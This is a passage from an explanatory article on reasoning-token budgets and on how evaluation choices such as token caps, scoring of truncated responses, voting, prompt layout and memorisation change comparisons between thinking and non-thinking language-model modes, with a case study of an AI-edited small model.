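| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.9% (17) | 52.5% (98) | 70.7% (195) |

With examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's first 43 extra tokens raised its accuracy by 38 points, and the next 161 raised it by 4. GPT-4o needed some written reasoning on these problems, but most of a normal chain of thought did little for accuracy.

The method depends on the model knowing how to write such drafts. Without examples, Claude gained less than 4 points over direct answers. The researchers suggest that models have seen few such drafts in training, which may also explain the larger losses in small models.

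### Training a model to fit its budget

Marie points out that forcing a thinking block to close early produces reasoning unlike anything the model saw in training. The natural remedy is to train the model with token limits.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems that ended with an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens". The target varied from 100 to 4,000 tokens, and the reward was

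reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

A correct response that misses its target length by 1,000 tokens receives a reward of 0.7 instead of 1. A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as an upper limit.

With limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher than the model it was trained from did with budget forcing. Budget forcing often cuts off reasoning in the middle of a step, whereas L1 has learned to fit its reasoning to the token limit.

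The same study compares short thinking with a normal written solution. Across four mathematics benchmarks, L1-Max scored 46.2% with an average of 720 tokens, while Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model of the same size, scored 41.0% with 752. At short lengths, L1-Max's solutions often contained only the answer, so nearly all of its reasoning was in the thinking block. A thinking block therefore doesn't have to use more tokens than a written solution. The 5-point lead is harder to interpret, because L1-Max also had far more training in mathematics.

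*HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training another model with both of L1's rewards and token limits from 1,024 to 16,384.

In *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained models on interrupted thinking instead of stating a limit in the prompt. During training, they closed the thinking block after about 1,000 tokens and allowed another 1,000 for the solution. To find out whether the thinking or the solution had improved, they had the original model write one and the trained model write the other. The table shows accuracy on the 2024 AIME for each thinking limit, with 1,000 tokens for the solution.

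| Thinking by | Solution by | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Original model | 2.1% | 4.8% | 20.0% |
| Trained model | Original model | 3.5% | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| Original model | Trained model | 10.8% | 14.2% | 26.4% |
| Trained model | Trained model | 13.5% | 17.5% | 27.9% |

Most of the gain at low limits came from the solution. The trained model had become better at continuing from incomplete reasoning. Its AIME solutions also grew slightly longer as the thinking limit fell, so some of the missing reasoning may have moved into them.

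These results also show that a separate answer budget isn't always enough without training. On LiveCodeBench, a 14-billion-parameter coding model stayed below 10% at total budgets under 4,000 tokens, even with tokens reserved for the solution. After training, it scored 37.3% with 1,000 tokens for reasoning and 1,000 for the solution. With no limit, it was about as accurate as before (58.4% against 58.1%) and used 37% fewer tokens. The smaller mathematics model's accuracy on the AIME with no limit fell from 41.0% to 35.0% after training.

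More recent work gives one model several settings. *When2Think* (2026) trains a model to choose both when to reason and how much. It reports pass@3, so its scores aren't comparable with the single-attempt results above. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, let the user choose instead. Their four modes range from an empty thinking block to unlimited thinking, and they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on all of them:

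| Setting | GSM8K | Thinking tokens | MATH500 | Thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, full thinking | 91.4% | 3,402 | 91.5% | 8,221 |
| Trained model, brief thinking | 90.3% | 495 | 86.5% | 1,563 |
| Trained model, empty block | 89.2% | 0 | 85.1% | 0 |
| Original model, empty block | 86.4% | 0 | 79.1% | 0 |

Brief thinking kept almost all of the accuracy on GSM8K with a seventh of the thinking tokens. But it was only 1.1 points better than an empty thinking block on GSM8K and 1.4 points better on MATH500. The lengths count only thinking tokens, not the written solution, so the table doesn't show which setting is more accurate for the same total number of tokens. The training target for brief thinking was 128 tokens, but the model averaged 495 on GSM8K and 1,563 on MATH500, so a strict cap near the target would have cut off many responses.

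## How evaluation choices change the verdict

Anyone who compares thinking and non-thinking modes has to decide which tokens to count, what to do with unfinished responses, how many attempts to allow and how to read the answers. These decisions can reverse the result even when the model's behavior stays the same.

### Ten invented problems

This constructed example uses invented numbers. A model attempts ten problems in two modes:

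- In thinking mode, it needs 400 tokens on four problems and 1,500 on the other six. If it can finish, it solves nine, including the four short ones.
- In non-thinking mode, it writes 200 tokens on every problem. It always solves seven and has a 20% chance of solving each of the other three.

Non-thinking mode therefore solves 7 + 3 × 0.2 = 7.6 of the 10 problems on average, or 76%. Thinking mode uses an average of (4 × 400 + 6 × 1,500) / 10 = 1,060 tokens per problem when no token limit cuts it off.

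| Method | Accuracy | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking, one sample | 76% | 200 |
| Thinking, cap of 500, unfinished responses count as wrong | 40% | 460 |
| Thinking, cap of 500, forced answers rescue two problems | 60% | about 460 |
| Thinking, cap of 500, a separate answer pass rescues four | 80% | 460 plus the answer pass |
| Thinking, cap of 2,000 | 90% | 1,060 |
| Five non-thinking samples, perfect checker | 90% | 1,000 |
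| Five non-thinking samples, majority vote | 72% | 1,000 |

### What the comparison holds equal

Nie and colleagues gave both modes the same token cap. In the example, thinking mode is 36 points behind at a cap of 500 tokens if unfinished responses count as wrong, and 14 points ahead at a cap of 2,000. Ma and colleagues matched average token use instead. Thinking mode can average 200 tokens only if it is capped at 200, and at that cap it finishes no responses, so non-thinking mode would win by 76% to 0%.

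Comparing methods at equal average token counts suits an operator who pays for thousands of responses and doesn't mind if a few are long. Equal token caps suit software that has to stop every response at the same point. For someone waiting for an answer, the delay matters more than either. At 100 tokens per second, a non-thinking response takes 2 seconds and a thinking response takes 4 or 15 seconds. Five non-thinking samples also take 2 seconds if they run in parallel, though together they use about as many tokens as an average thinking response.

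Price also depends on the input. Suppose each problem comes with a 10,000-token document, and an input token costs a fifth as much as an output token. The table gives the price of answering one problem as an equivalent number of output tokens.

| Method | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| One non-thinking sample | 200 | 2,200 |
| One thinking response, uncapped | 1,060 | 3,060 |
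| Five non-thinking samples | 1,000 | 11,000 |

Without the document, thinking costs about five times as much as one non-thinking sample. With the document, thinking costs only 1.4 times as much, and taking five non-thinking samples becomes by far the most expensive option because the model reads the document five times.

*TimeStampEval* (McCammon, 2025) tested models on inputs of this kind, asking them to find a quotation in a transcript of the US Congress and return its start and end times. The main transcript had 2,800 sentences, or about 120,000 tokens. With the worst prompt layout, thinking raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from about 37% to between 72% and 77%, typically using only 600 to 850 reasoning tokens. Even if an output token cost ten times as much as an input token, 850 reasoning tokens would add only about 7% to the price of a query.

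With the best layout, which put the question before the transcript and each sentence before its timestamps, thinking raised accuracy from about 89% to 95% or 96%. The same model gained 6 to 7 points from reasoning with this layout and 35 to 40 points with the worst one, on the same task. A researcher who tested only the worst layout would credit reasoning with an improvement that a better prompt could mostly have achieved without it.

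The layout also affects the price. With prompt caching, some providers charge less for the start of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text. McCammon points out that this discount can make putting the transcript first and the question last look cheaper, although that order was less accurate.

Extra input can also raise accuracy without adding output tokens. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, filler and repeated questions did this for Claude Opus 4.5. A comparison that counted only output tokens would omit the extra input tokens behind that gain.

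Another measure is the number of tokens used per correct answer. In the constructed example, non-thinking mode uses 200 / 0.76 = 263 tokens per correct answer and uncapped thinking uses 1,060 / 0.9 = 1,178. But this measure ignores the harm done by wrong answers. A model that wrote five tokens per problem and got one in ten right would use only 50 tokens per correct answer, so it would rank ahead of both modes despite getting 90% of the problems wrong.

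The cost of each additional correct answer is often a more useful measure. Over the ten problems, thinking uses 8,600 more tokens and solves 1.4 more problems, or about 6,100 tokens per extra correct answer. At GPT-6 Astra's output price, that is 31 cents, which is a lot to pay for answering a quiz question but very little for fixing a bug in a payment system.

### What happens at the cap

At a cap of 500 tokens, thinking mode in the example scores 40%, 60% or 80%, depending only on how the software handles the six unfinished responses. That range runs from 36 points behind non-thinking mode to 4 points ahead. If unfinished responses score zero, thinking mode doesn't take the lead until the cap reaches 1,500 tokens, but with a separate answer pass it is already ahead at 500.

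Researchers should score unfinished responses by the rule that the real system follows. If a chatbot stops in the middle of its thinking and shows the user nothing, a score of zero is fair. If the developer can force an answer or run a second pass, zero understates what the system can do. If the second pass can add up to 200 tokens to a 500-token limit, thinking mode can use 700 tokens per problem, and non-thinking mode should get the same limit.

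### One attempt, a vote or a checker

In the example, five non-thinking samples use about as many tokens as one uncapped thinking response. On each of the three hard problems, at least one of five independent samples is correct with probability 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%. If a perfect checker picks a correct sample whenever there is one, the expected score is 7 + 3 × 0.67 ≈ 9 problems, the same as with thinking.

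A majority vote does much worse. If the wrong samples all give the same wrong answer, the correct answer wins only when it gets at least three of the five votes, which happens 5.8% of the time. The expected score is then about 72%, lower than with a single sample despite using five times as many samples. If no two wrong samples agreed, two correct ones would be enough to win, and the expected score would be about 80%, with ties broken at random.

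How much voting helps depends on whether the model's mistakes are scattered or systematic, which pass@k doesn't measure. This is one reason NoThinking's pass@k results are most useful for proofs, where software can check each attempt. A fair test would also let thinking mode use the checker, for example by trying again after a rejected answer.

### How the scoring program reads answers

Direct-answer scores depend heavily on format, as in Kojima and colleagues' StrategyQA experiments. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on every GPQA Diamond question 100 times with each prompt. Scores fell when the prompt omitted the instruction to reply in the form "The correct answer is …". The models may have answered worse without it, or their answers may have been harder to read.

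Changing "Please answer" to "I order you to answer" moved GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 points in either direction, but barely changed its average over the full set because the changes cancelled out. One example of a model failing without reasoning, or succeeding without it, is therefore very weak evidence of whether models need reasoning.

Scoring rules also differ in how they treat near misses. In McCammon's tests, answers were off by exactly one sentence in 12% to 16% of cases when the question followed a transcript in its original format, and in about 5% with the best layout. Accepting near misses would remove 7 to 11 points of the difference between the layouts.

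### Decoding settings and repeated runs

Decoding settings can favour one mode. The Qwen team warns that greedy decoding can cause repetition in thinking mode, so a test that uses it in both modes still puts thinking at a disadvantage. Using each mode's recommended settings avoids this, but the comparison then measures the combined effect of mode and settings.

Meincke and colleagues set the temperature to 0 throughout, which should remove almost all randomness, but the models still gave inconsistent answers to identical prompts. When the researchers counted only questions that a model got right on every run, most results were barely better than guessing.

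The number of problems matters too. The AIME has 15 problems per paper, and researchers usually combine the year's two papers for a total of 30. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, the standard error of its score from one attempt at each is about 9 percentage points, which is larger than many differences between methods. Running each problem many times reduces the error from random sampling, but it doesn't make 30 problems representative of mathematics.

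A paired test, which compares two methods problem by problem, helps detect small differences. Greenblatt used one because a model mostly gets the same problems right with and without filler or repetition. With this test and 907 problems, a gain of 6 points was far too large to be due to chance.

### Qwen3.5-0.8B and the sixfold gain

In November 2026, a dispute over Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model with 0.8 billion parameters, involved several of these choices. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra access to the model's weights and asked it to improve the model's mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1% with the same sampling settings. Headlines called this a sixfold improvement.

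The unedited model scored so badly because it repeated itself. In thinking mode, 93% of its responses hit the cap of 32,768 tokens. Astra found a pattern in the network's internal activity that set off the repetition, then changed two layers so they no longer produced the pattern. The share of responses at the cap fell to 33%. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, notes that the researchers also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, and its score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. He also points out that they didn't compare the edit with simpler ways to stop the loops, such as different decoding settings.

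The next day, a GitHub user made a comparison of that kind, according to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). The user first reproduced the low score in thinking mode, getting 7.2% with 93.1% of responses at the cap. The user then turned thinking off and applied Qwen's recommended settings for that mode, keeping the same cap. The unedited model scored between 44.0% and 51.7%, depending on how the user counted answers, and only 0.3% of responses (6 of 2,000) reached the cap.

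Jonathan Coletti then tested both versions of the model in both modes. Novaknown gives these scores on MATH500:

| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.4% | 45.8% |
| Edited by Astra | 50.2% | 43.6% |

Thinking seems to lower accuracy by 38 points in the unedited model and raise it by 7 in the edited one. The edit slightly lowered accuracy with thinking off, so it can't have made the model much better at mathematics. It fixed a fault that had kept thinking mode from finishing. Takehi and colleagues similarly write in the body of their post that fixing loops lets the model finish answers it could already work out.

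The settings may have made the looping worse. Qwen leaves thinking off by default for this model and warns that it is prone to loops with thinking on. In that mode, Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 for most text tasks and a cap of 81,920 tokens for competition mathematics. Takehi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a cap of 32,768 tokens. They reply that they chose a reasonable setting in which the model loops, and that turning thinking off "does not fix the weights". This is a fair defence of the repair, but it doesn't justify using 7.9% as the measure of what the unedited model could do.

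The model's answers could also be long with thinking off. When the GitHub user lowered the cap to 8,000 tokens, the non-thinking score dropped to 30.0%, so at least 14 points of the score at the higher cap seem to have come from responses longer than that. The rerun shows that this model can do without its thinking block, but gives no evidence that it can do without written reasoning.

The counting rule alone moved the non-thinking score by almost 8 points, and the scoring of unfinished responses may have mattered even more. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reports that at a cap of 4,096 tokens, the unedited model closed its thinking block on only one or two of 500 problems but still scored 15.4%, so nearly all of its credit came from responses with unfinished thinking. That score is about twice the 7.9% that Takehi and colleagues measured with eight times as many tokens. More tokens can't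 have made the model less able, so the difference probably comes from how the two studies scored unfinished responses or from their decoding settings.

Syed also made a competing repair by training up to 139,750 of the model's weights on its own correct solutions, which took a few minutes. Which repair is better depends on the cap:

| Repair | Thinking mode, about 4,000 tokens | About 32,000 tokens |
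|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 6.7% | 52.1% |
| Syed's edit | 39.5% | 45.6–45.7% |

Syed's edit scored highest at every cap up to 16,000 tokens. Astra's edit combined with a half-strength version of Syed's scored 62.2% at about 32,000 tokens and used half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. That is more than 10 points above the best non-thinking score in the rerun, which suggests that thinking can help even this small model once it stops looping. The comparison is uneven, though, because Syed's edit also trained the model on solved mathematics problems, and the non-thinking mode got no similar training.

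### Memorised answers

A direct answer may be correct because the benchmark's questions and answers were in the training data, which is known as *contamination*. The model can then recall the answer in one forward pass without working it out.

Before building a new dataset, Greenblatt tested Claude Opus 4.5 on the MATH benchmark and on past problems from the AIME and the AMC contests that lead up to it. With no written working, the model got 80% to 90% right. Guessing can't explain the AIME results, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The same model got only 45% on Greenblatt's 907 problems, which are mostly much easier than the AIME.

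To look for memorisation, Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 rate each problem's difficulty and then compared the ratings with the share it solved. Without memorisation, accuracy should fall as problems get harder. Accuracy had no relation to difficulty on the familiar sources, but it fell smoothly on the 907 problems. With each problem stated five times, the model solved about half of the ones it estimated would take a good student three to four minutes. Around 40 of the 907 problems came from a contest held after the model's training data ended, and accuracy on them was not very different from accuracy on the rest at the same level of difficulty.

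A difficulty curve is an imperfect test for memorisation. The model being tested also rated the problems' difficulty, and the curve can be flat because every problem is easy for the model. If the model has memorised a similar share of easy and hard problems, the curve will still slope down, but from a higher starting point. A new exam is a stronger test, but it usually has few problems.

Memorisation makes reasoning look less useful than it is. Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the problems and gets them right in either mode. On the rest, it scores d with direct answers and r with reasoning. Then

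measured gain from reasoning = (1 − m) × (r − d)

Opus 4.5's measured gain from reasoning, r − d, is about 45 points on the 907 problems. If the model had memorised half of a similar set, the measured gain would be about 23 points, although reasoning would help it just as much on a problem it hadn't seen.

This matters for the comparisons on MATH500, whose problems all come from MATH. When a model does nearly as well on MATH500 without its thinking block, partial memorisation is one possible reason, although Greenblatt's result doesn't show that the small open models in those studies had memorised the answers. Their low non-thinking scores on the AIME make wholesale memorisation of that test unlikely. Memorisation can also distort comparisons between a new instruction-tuned model and an older reasoning model, because the newer one may have seen more of the test.

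### Budget-aware evaluation

Researchers raised the problem of unequal budgets before reasoning models became common. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared elaborate prompting methods, such as having several copies of a model debate an answer, with a simple majority vote over ordinary chains of thought. The elaborate methods had often looked better because they used more computation. With a similar budget, the simple vote frequently beat them, and some elaborate methods got worse as the budget grew.

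The same lesson applies to thinking modes, but truncation can also put the method that uses more tokens at an unfair disadvantage. Work from 2025 and 2026 has therefore moved towards reporting accuracy at several token caps, as Nie and colleagues and Syed did, and towards separating different uses of a budget, as Hariri and colleagues recommend. McCammon also reports cost and waiting time, in dollars per correct answer and seconds per query.

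Reporting results at several token caps would have prevented much of the confusion over Qwen3.5-0.8B's two repairs, since the better choice at 4,000 tokens differs from the better choice at 32,000. It wouldn't have revealed the problem with the baseline, though. The looping model scores low at every cap in thinking mode, and only results with thinking off show that it can do far better.

### What a comparison has to report

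The evidence a study needs depends on which claim it makes:

| Claim | What readers need in order to check it |
|---|---|
| The model can answer with no written working | How the researchers turned thinking off; how many outputs contained only the answer; how many the scoring program couldn't read; the score from guessing; accuracy by difficulty or on new problems |
| The model can answer without a thinking block | How the block was closed; the length of the written solutions; the same model's score with thinking on and room to finish |
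| The model scores higher without the block under a given limit | Accuracy at several caps; the share of responses that reached each cap and how they were scored; average and longest responses; input tokens; the number of samples and how the final answer was chosen |

A study that makes any of these three claims should also report the full prompt, the decoding settings it used and those the developer recommends, the number of problems and runs, and the resulting statistical error. If it reports a price, it should give the date and say whether the price includes caching.

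The raw outputs are more useful than any of these figures because readers can rescore them under a different rule. Takehi and colleagues published theirs, along with every prompt and the evaluation behind each number. Within a day, an outsider had reproduced their baseline and found how much of it depended on one setting.
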